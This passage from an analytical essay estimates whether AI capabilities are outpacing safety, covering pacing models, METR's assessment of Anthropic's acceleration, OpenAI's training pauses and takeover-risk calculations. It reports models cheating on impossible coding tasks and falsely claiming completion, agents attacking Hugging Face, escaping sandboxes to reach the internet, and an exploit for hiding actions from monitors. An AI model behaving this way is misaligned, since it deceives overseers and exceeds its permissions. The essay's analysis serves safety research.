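| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Developers used both benchmarks to measure alignment with human preferences. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so MT-Bench correlated with capability about as strongly as an ordinary capability test did. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present general progress as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, so they recommended that designers of new benchmarks measure and report the correlation.

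A high correlation does not show that capability progress raises the threshold. Chatbot Arena users may prefer a cleverer model's answers whether or not the model is safer to run. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable system is less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if someone misuses it.

In their experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for training methods that improved safety scores while largely preserving capability, and they found them for all ten failures. Those scores can therefore improve without capability progress. Capability progress has also not removed misbehaviour by itself. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases.

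### What researchers can learn from current models

Amodei calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view because it gave researchers a real case of misaligned agents working together. The speed with which automated researchers reduced failures in existing models also supports it.

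If Amodei is right, researchers can keep learning from these models while companies slow down, as in the earlier example where safety progress depends on the level of capability. But if researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, as his comparison with bacteria suggests, they may also learn little about superintelligent models from today's. The fixes Chen and colleagues found did work on larger models, but even those were much weaker than the best available.

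Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Even allowing for those plans, he does not think developers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Amodei makes a more modest claim, that a year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, so they could both be right. The experiments support Amodei's claim for failures that people can already measure. They give little reason to expect equally fast progress on the problems that worry Lifland, because researchers would first have to work out what to measure.

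Companies could make their plans more concrete by giving safety researchers new models first. Amodei's proposed wait between models would do this, because it restricts only capability research. Suppose developers release a model every six months, and each one doubles the speed of both kinds of research. With a 90-day wait, capability researchers would use the older model about half the time and work, on average, at 75 percent of their speed without the wait. This would raise g from 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's 14-day wait would raise it only to about 0.62.

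## Whether capabilities are pulling ahead

The examples so far set g at 0.5 or 0.6 for convenience, because nobody has measured it. Estimating g would require measuring the top speed of capabilities and the speed of the safety threshold on the same scale. Researchers have far better data on capabilities than on safety.

### One top speed or several

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can never go faster than speed 1, and this limit is the same every year. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits that assumption fairly well from late 2024 onwards. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year.

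Over a longer period, progress has had at least two speeds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90 percent faster in April 2024. It finds a smaller acceleration, 40 percent in October 2024, in the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But for any single measure, several curves that keep bending upwards also fit well, so Epoch can't give a precise growth rate.

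Whether a speed is constant also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles at equal intervals, from one hour to two, four and then eight, rises steadily on a logarithmic scale but accelerates when measured in hours. Fudenberg and Koh need a scale on which each extra unit of capability raises a firm's profit by the same percentage and the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. There is no particular reason to expect one scale to meet both conditions.

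The latest evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4.

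The next table applies these figures to the example where g was 0.6. It assumes that safety research did not speed up, which is probably too pessimistic given what automated researchers can already do. The units are months of full-speed work at the old pace.

| Top speed, compared with before | New value of g | D after a year of racing | Pause that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 8 months |
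| 1.1 | 0.55 | 6.0 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 9.6 | 16 months |
| 1.9 | 0.32 | 15.6 | 26 months |
| 2.9 | 0.21 | 27.6 | 46 months |

The choice of analysis changes the growth of D almost fivefold before anyone has said a word about how fast safety is advancing.

Anthropic's speed also may not be the speed of the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the leading firm, and a company that is catching up can double its speed without making the leader any faster. The lower figure for all developers would fit with Anthropic catching up. METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

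However, released models may give a misleading picture of the frontier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Globaia explains that METR's estimate is higher than the one Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Epoch's straight line and METR's doubling can therefore both be right for the models they cover.

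### Faster, or getting faster

A doubled speed would be easy to add to the model, since only the unit changes. A speed that keeps rising is harder to add, because g then falls every month unless safety research accelerates too. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish a steady speed from a rising one. Suppose progress over the past year averaged 1.9 times the old speed. Anthropic may have moved at 1.9 times the old speed all year, or it may have started at the old speed and grown at a constant percentage rate to 3.2 times that speed. If the pattern continues, the next year will bring as much progress as 1.9 years at the old speed in the first case and 6.1 years in the second.

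METR's findings favor the rising speed, but not conclusively. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

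Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

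Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much help researchers must be getting. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the old progress and hasn't sped up, better methods have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

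√(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Because the size of the acceleration is uncertain, she estimates that four to nine times the labour would be needed.

Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Companies used to make up for this by hiring and buying more compute. To stay at the new speed, Anthropic would need AI's contribution to keep growing, so Cotra thinks today's increase may be about tenfold. Employees who use the strongest internal model report that it makes them about twelve times as productive, twice what they reported for an earlier model a few months before. These figures come from informal polls, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started instead from an eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic contributor merges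 per day. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

If Cotra is right, a constant speed would be something of a coincidence, because AI's help would have to grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research. Progress would accelerate if AI's help grew faster than that, and in a naive extrapolation of hers, superintelligence arrives within a year. Slower growth would let the speed gradually fall back. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments mattered more, even a large rise in labour would speed up progress only a little.

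AI research still depends on people, so Anthropic's acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly as an assistant. McCandlish reads METR's report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company can evidently go about twice as fast well before AI can build its own successor. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

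### Whether companies choose their speed

In the model, each firm can drop to any speed at any moment. Real companies showed in 2026 that they can stop parts of their work at short notice.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately paused some internal work with its frontier models, including runs in which they could execute code. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold at that point, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

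OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it halted reinforcement learning and all internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October.

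The two pauses add up to 25 days. Even if all work had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have averaged 73 percent of top speed from July to September. To average 60 percent, the safe pace at g = 0.6, it would have had to stop all work for 37 days. Much of its work continued during the pauses, so the actual slowdown was smaller.

OpenAI's aim was nevertheless close to the model's. Its August statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks", which in the model means keeping D below zero. But a steadily rising threshold describes the September pause badly. At g = 0.6, eleven days of waiting would undo only about 16 days of racing, whereas OpenAI was repairing specific weaknesses, and each repair could raise the threshold at once. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments,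 and before restarting it fixed the previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that had let them escape and reach the live internet. So engineers can raise a threshold within days if it depends on containment, but nobody has shown that they can do so if it depends on alignment.

The repairs may also be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

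Anthropic has mostly delayed work in advance instead of stopping it after an incident. It has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models. More than 100 others will follow. These details come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of Amodei's second essay. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough in January. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because they take people directly from capability research.

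Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical. No one outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. The author does believe that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

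A rival could not tell from public scores whether a company had paused for six weeks. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, while Epoch's 90 percent interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, is 2.8 points wide (140.9 to 143.7). The pause would also offset only part of the acceleration. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old speed and stopped completely for six weeks, it would still average 1.7 times the old speed over the year.

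### What rivals did

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires rivals to slow down together. Several rivals supported Amodei's call in September, but no company has publicly matched Anthropic's delay. Commentary in Freedom Bunker contrasted Google's four Gemini 4 releases with Anthropic's restraint. These releases are weak evidence about Google's response, because the last came out on 18 November, before Amodei's second essay, and Google must have trained all four earlier. Google's next training run would be better evidence if outsiders could see when it began.

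Companies that pause are also thinking about developers who won't. When OpenAI announced its August measures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for the same kind of development outside the company, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If the whole American industry halted for six weeks and Chinese developers did not, the industry would lose about a fifth of the average lead, or a third of the smallest one. One such halt would leave most of the lead intact, but five in a row would use up the average lead.

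There is no clear sign that investors punished the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the essay, but this is weak evidence of how investors reacted, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. In the model, if a rival's speed stays the same, a firm always earns less by slowing down. A company whose customers or investors value caution might lose less than the model assumes.

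The events of 2026 therefore support the assumption that speed is a choice, at least over weeks, but they include no example of the mutual restraint that the model allows. OpenAI slowed down after failures in its own systems and restarted when it had repaired them. Anthropic acted on its own judgement. Both firms' actions are compatible with a race in which each firm occasionally stops to fix something.

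### Risk ratings from one model to the next

Safety has no equivalent of Epoch's capabilities index. The closest thing to a repeated measurement is a series of risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models and that METR reviews.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (March 2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

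The later reviews in the series deal with a different danger, the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its employees used the model, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked ways AI research could accelerate substantially. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

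The change from "very low" in 2025 to "low" in 2026 doesn't show that the danger grew, because the two ratings concern different dangers and nobody has defined how much worse "low" is than "very low". METR's move from objection in May to agreement in November isn't good evidence of a trend either. In November METR could compare Anthropic's claims with extensive internal data, so its agreement may reflect better evidence rather than safer models.

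The early-warning threshold is a trigger in the company's own rules and is different from X. Anthropic's policy has a related trigger for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance, or are about to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this condition imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. The trigger is about how fast capabilities are advancing, so a company could meet it regardless of how good its safeguards are.

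METR's *Featured Research* lists six such reviews and investigations between October 2025 and August 2026, including a test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Almost every one addresses a new question. This is sensible for managing risk, because the most urgent danger changes, but it also means that the results don't form a trend.

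A better data series may come from METR, whose *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to start tracking unintended behaviour by models systematically over time in 2026. METR also wanted to work out how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale. If researchers knew how capable a system could become before a given monitor stopped catching it, they would have measured X for at least one safeguard.

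### More incidents, or more dangerous models

Many people took the incidents of 2026 as proof that safety was falling behind. The attack in July reached Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

The number of known incidents depends on three quantities:

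known incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share that people discover.

The same increase in known incidents is compatible with models having become more dangerous or less dangerous. Suppose known incidents increased twelvefold. If companies ran four times as many agents and discovered twice as large a share of incidents, incidents per run rose by half. If they ran six times as many agents and discovered three times as large a share, incidents per run fell by a third.

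Agent use has certainly grown, and Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code is one sign of it. Discovery of incidents has also improved, because after July OpenAI searched for past ones. Such a search makes the earlier record look worse even if the models haven't changed, so the more than 100 organisations can't be counted as 100 new failures.

There is some evidence that newer models are also harder to contain. In July, before the public knew who was behind the attack, OpenAI described how a new model behaved when it met an obstacle in its test environment. Earlier models would stop and return to the user, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment. This comparison is more informative than a count of incidents because it shows how different models respond to the same kind of obstacle, regardless of how many agents the company runs.

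Human choices about access contributed too. OpenAI says the model that drove the July attack was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The company had given models access to a service for installing software, and in a small part of training it allowed agents to delegate work to one another. The September incident began with a configuration error. A mistake like that can put a system above the safety threshold even if its abilities haven't changed, because the threshold depends on the precautions around the system.

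Wider use and better detection probably explain a large part of the rise in known incidents. OpenAI's comparison suggests that D also grew for this one safeguard, but it can't show by how much.

### What it would take to measure g

Since D = A − X, the threshold's rise equals the growth in capabilities minus the growth in D. If researchers could estimate the hazard rate at two dates, they could work backwards. Suppose that firms race for a year and gain 14 points on Epoch's index, while the hazard rate climbs from 1 to 2 percent a year. With a linear hazard, the answer depends on how much danger each point above the threshold adds:

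| Danger added per point above X | Rise in D | Rise in X | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year | 10 points | 4 points | 0.29 |
| 0.2 percent a year | 5 points | 9 points | 0.64 |
| 0.5 percent a year | 2 points | 12 points | 0.86 |

Real risk ratings are given in words, so researchers would also have to guess the hazard rates. If the models are still below the threshold, the hazard is zero at both dates and the method gives no answer.

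Evaluators could measure g more directly, without hazard rates, by taking one safeguard, such as a monitoring system or a restricted test environment, and finding the most capable model that it reliably handles. They would record that model's index score and repeat the test each year with the best safeguards then available. If that score rose from 150 to 158 in a year while the frontier rose by 14 points, g for that safeguard would be 8/14, or 0.57. Two tests would be enough to calculate a speed, but checking whether the speed is constant would take at least three. If the score reached only 160 a year later, progress on that safeguard would have slowed from 8 points a year to 2.

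No published review contains such a series. Researchers score capability on shared tasks that many models attempt, but safety reviewers usually judge one company's precautions for one set of models. This difference is a practical form of the objection that capability and control have no common unit. The obstacle isn't permanent, but measuring a single safeguard would give only one of several thresholds, and the lowest threshold sets the limit.

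The incidents give a few rough estimates of the safety threshold. Earlier models stopped at a barrier that the new one sometimes tried to get past, so the threshold for that environment probably lay between their capability levels. OpenAI's repairs in September then raised the threshold, but nobody will know by how much until a stronger model gets out or a long series of attempts fails. This kind of threshold stays flat for months, then jumps when engineers discover what was wrong.

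## How large the hazard is and what delay buys

Even if evaluators measured g, they would know only how fast the safety threshold rises. To decide how long to wait, people also need to know how dangerous it is to be above the threshold and how much of that danger a month of safety research removes.

### No catastrophes to count

AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind these models describe, so the hazard rate can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. A clean record is weak evidence of safety. If the hazard rate had been 1 percent a month for the past four years, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would have been e^(−0.48), or 62 percent. Only a rate above about 6 percent a month would have made four safe years less than 5 percent likely. The record also covers only the AI built so far, and far more capable systems could be very dangerous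 even if today's hazard is zero.

Smaller accidents happen more often than catastrophes, but nobody knows what fraction of them grow into catastrophes. Suppose companies have a hundred serious incidents a year. The hazard rate is 10 percent a year if one incident in a thousand grows into a catastrophe, but only 0.1 percent if one in a hundred thousand does.

If a single failure is irreversible, risk assessors can't wait for one and learn from it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, therefore proposes that they estimate how much risk a company will create over a coming period, even though its models and methods change quickly. Assessors don't yet publish such estimates. The project notes, for example, that a METR risk report doesn't quantify the risk. Every probability that follows is therefore somebody's judgment.

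### What the estimates cover

The highest figure, a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, comes from an AI Futures Project example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. In the same example, if the government capped each company's risk, the chance would fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The project offers these numbers "for the sake of example", as what imaginary assessors might conclude, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

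An AI takeover is hard to date. An early sign would be that a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, and a late sign would be more than a billion deaths. Governments might have lost the power to intervene long before those deaths.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites lower figures. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100 at 25 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan doesn't say which event or period the questions covered.

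| Probability | Event | Period and conditions | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | 18-month takeoff at full speed | 1.39 |
| 40% | Irreversible AI takeover | Takeoff with capped risk | 0.51 |
| 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 0.29 |
| 5–10% | Not stated by Gan | Not stated by Gan | 0.05–0.11 |

The 75 and 25 percent figures don't necessarily conflict. Samotsvety's forecast covers every way the century could go, including those without a full-speed takeoff. Someone who gives such a takeoff a one in three chance, and thinks AI won't take over without one, can accept both figures, since a third of 75 percent is 25 percent.

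The highest probability, 75 percent, is 15 times the lowest, 5 percent, but its cumulative hazard is 27 times as high.

### What they would mean for competing firms

These differences are large enough to change what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would do. To compare the estimates with the model's cutoffs, the table assumes that each probability is spread evenly over 18 months of racing and that the same hazard rate continues for as long as the firms race. It uses the two sets of cutoffs from the earlier examples, 5 and 10 percent a year for ordinary profits and 17 and 35 percent a year for more lucrative AI.

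| Chance of catastrophe in 18 months | Hazard rate per year | Equilibria with ordinary profits | Equilibria with more lucrative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92% | Pacing only | Pacing only |
| 25% | 19% | Pacing only | Racing and pacing |
| 10% | 7% | Racing and pacing | Racing only |
| 5% | 3.4% | Racing only | Racing only |

The comparison is rough, because the forecasters didn't all have the same 18 months in mind and the profit figures are only examples. Still, plausible estimates fall in all three ranges. In this model, the people who fear AI most have the best reason to expect companies to slow down on their own, provided the companies share their fears. A company that believes the survey figures would race, even if the true chance of catastrophe were 75 percent.

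### From two opinions to 8.3 percent a month

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's two figures to infer how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the drop from 75 to 40 percent stands for the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, safety research continues with its usual 5 percent of compute. Afterwards, developers follow the full-speed path exactly, one year late. The calculation then has four steps:

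1. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.511.
2. The pause itself adds some danger. The systems that exist at the start have a hazard rate of 0.00235 a month, which falls as research proceeds, so the year adds 0.018.
3. That leaves 0.511 − 0.018 = 0.493 for the rest of the takeoff, which is 0.356 times the original 1.386.
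4. If each month of research multiplies all later hazard by the same factor, the factor is the twelfth root of 0.356, or 0.917. A month of research therefore removes 8.3 percent of later hazard.

Put together, 1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 ≈ 0.511, which gives back the 40 percent.

The reasoning is circular if anyone uses it to show that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, because Gan chose 8.3 percent to make that true. A different opinion about the safer case would have produced a different productivity:

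| Assumed chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause | Later hazard removed by a month of research |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 14.5% |

Gan says openly that the results describe a scenario built from risk judgments and are not estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

It is also questionable to read the 40 percent as the effect of a pause alone, because the AI Futures Project expects a risk cap both to delay development and to give companies a reason to use safer but more expensive designs, pay for better monitoring, and withdraw models they catch misbehaving. If these measures and the extra year of research each reduced the hazard by the same factor, a month of research would remove only about 4 percent of it.

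The project wants most of the extra time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment, while Gan puts the whole year at the beginning. If the project is right that late months reduce risk more, a year at the beginning would leave the risk above 40 percent, and 8.3 percent is too high for the early months.

### What a monthly cap can promise

The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent per company per month as an example of a cap. With three leading companies, that allows a cumulative hazard of 0.03 a month, which reaches the 40 percent level after 17 months. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same cap would allow a 59 percent chance of takeover. The project concedes that even 1 percent is enormous compared with the American limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000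 times that hourly rate.

Governments can't delay for as long as they like either. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan therefore asks whether a government could promise both to keep the hazard under a cap and to delay no capability by more than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets the cap at a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each.

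Without any safety research, the most capable system at the end of takeoff would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for takeoff at full speed and 12 for delay. Research could therefore be less productive than Gan's fitted value, but below 0.57 of that value (17.2/30), no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

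This minimum is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the more capable systems. Gan also describes a workable policy called learn-then-replay. For a year, companies put all their compute into safety research and build nothing stronger. They then follow the full-speed path a year late. By then that path takes only an eighth of their compute, and the rest still goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can keep both promises.

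| | Cap of 1.6% per company | Cap of 1% per company |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum productivity for any policy | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Minimum for learn-then-replay | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The figures in the last column apply Gan's formulas to the AI Futures Project's own example cap.

Customers would receive no AI services for two and a half years and would lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a milder version would be enough. Companies would spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then divide their compute among customers, safety and capability research. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent, while the full version would reduce it to 2 percent at the fitted productivity.

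The drop in risk from 40 percent to 2 percent depends entirely on Gan's assumption that extra compute speeds up safety research. If extra compute didn't speed it up, learn-then-replay at the fitted productivity would leave the risk at 40 percent.

Learn-then-replay is much safer than the cap requires. If companies stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than in the full-speed takeoff. A government that wants to limit total risk should therefore cap the total as well as the monthly rate.

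People who think the danger is much lower can still use some of these results. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starting from a danger of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 leaves the minimum productivities unchanged, because Gan lowers the cap in proportion to the danger. At 25 percent, the cap would be about a third of a percent per company per month. A government that left the cap at 1 percent could keep its promises more easily.

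The benefit of extra safety work, however, depends on how likely catastrophe is without it. Gan tests a policy that moves compute from customers to safety research, especially early in takeoff, without delaying any new capability. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in another. It cuts the cumulative hazard roughly in half in both cases, but the probability falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. People who disagree about the danger may therefore agree on how much safety research reduces the hazard and still disagree on how much to give up for it.

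### When another month stops being worthwhile

Because delay makes later systems safer but prolongs exposure to existing dangers, another month of it reduces the total risk only as long as

m × A > w,

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which research reduces it per month, and w is the hazard of waiting for a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* traces this condition to Damon Binder's "A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk" (2021) and Nick Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026).

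Suppose a company could deploy a powerful system today with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.223. Safety research removes 8.3 percent of this hazard each month, a rate that nobody can change, so m is 0.086. Waiting adds a hazard of 0.002 a month, for example because a careless rival might deploy first. The first month of delay removes 0.086 × 0.223 = 0.019 of the hazard, almost ten times what waiting adds. Each later month removes less, because less hazard remains. After 26 months, the monthly reduction has fallen to 0.002, the same as the hazard of waiting, so the company should deploy. The total chance of catastrophe, including the wait, is then 7.3 percent. If the company waited twice as long, it would be 10 percent.

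Slower safety research can make the best delay either longer or shorter:

| Later hazard removed each month | Best delay | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 26 months | 7.3% |
| 4.2% | 36 months | 11% |
| 2.0% | 40 months | 16% |
| 0.8% | None | 20% |

If research is moderately slow, the company needs more time to reach an acceptable risk, but if research achieves almost nothing, waiting adds danger and has little benefit. Pessimism about alignment is therefore a reason for a longer delay only if research makes enough progress to outweigh the danger of waiting.

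The example assumes that safety research doesn't make waiting safer. In Gan's scenario it does, because the research also protects people from existing systems. The benefit of another month's delay and the risk during that month then shrink in the same proportion. If the first month of a pause is worthwhile, so is every later one, and only the threat from a rival ends the pause.

When a pause begins still matters. At the start of takeoff in Gan's scenario, a month's pause saves 0.119 and loses 0.002. From month 15.9 onwards, it loses more than it saves, because the newest systems are already dangerous and only about two months of development remain. This turning point moves to month 16.7 if the compute freed by the pause goes to safety research, and to month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

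According to Gan, Bostrom also considers cases where a later pause is more useful because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that gives the freed compute to safety. If research productivity triples during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later systems, the best pause starts at month 9.2. It leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so choosing the wrong date adds little risk in that case.

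The condition also leaves out what people lose by getting AI later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If people would accept an extra 0.001 of cumulative hazard to get the benefits of AI a month sooner, the best delay in the first example falls from 26 months to about 22. People who value the benefits more would stop waiting even earlier.

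### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes to reduce the risk greatly with an extra year or two, while Lifland wants many years to make it very small. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

The main number they disagree about is the productivity of safety research. The next table shows what a pause at the start of takeoff would achieve at different productivities. It uses Gan's 75 percent risk at full speed and Gan's hazard for existing systems, and it assumes a constant rate of learning.

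| Later hazard removed each month | 1-year pause | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 40% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 4.2% | 57% | 41% | 14% | 6% |
| 2.1% | 67% | 58% | 37% | 19% |
| 0.9% | 72% | 69% | 61% | 49% |

Amodei is right that two years would greatly reduce the risk if the rate is 8.3 percent a month. At 2.1 percent, even ten years would leave a risk of 19 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this is a dispute about g. If capabilities are one year of full-speed work above the threshold, a pause of one to two years is enough when g is between 0.5 and 1, but ten years are needed when g is 0.1. The two sides could also disagree about how far above the threshold capabilities will be when the pause begins.

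Statements from the AI Futures Project imply different productivities for safety research. Its August example, as Gan interprets it, implies a productivity of 8.3 percent a month. But in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow that plan. With the table's starting risk, a ten-year pause would leave a 15 percent risk if research removed about 2.4 percent of later hazard a month. This comparison is loose because Kokotajlo may assume a different starting risk, and Plan A allows slow development instead of stopping it for ten years.

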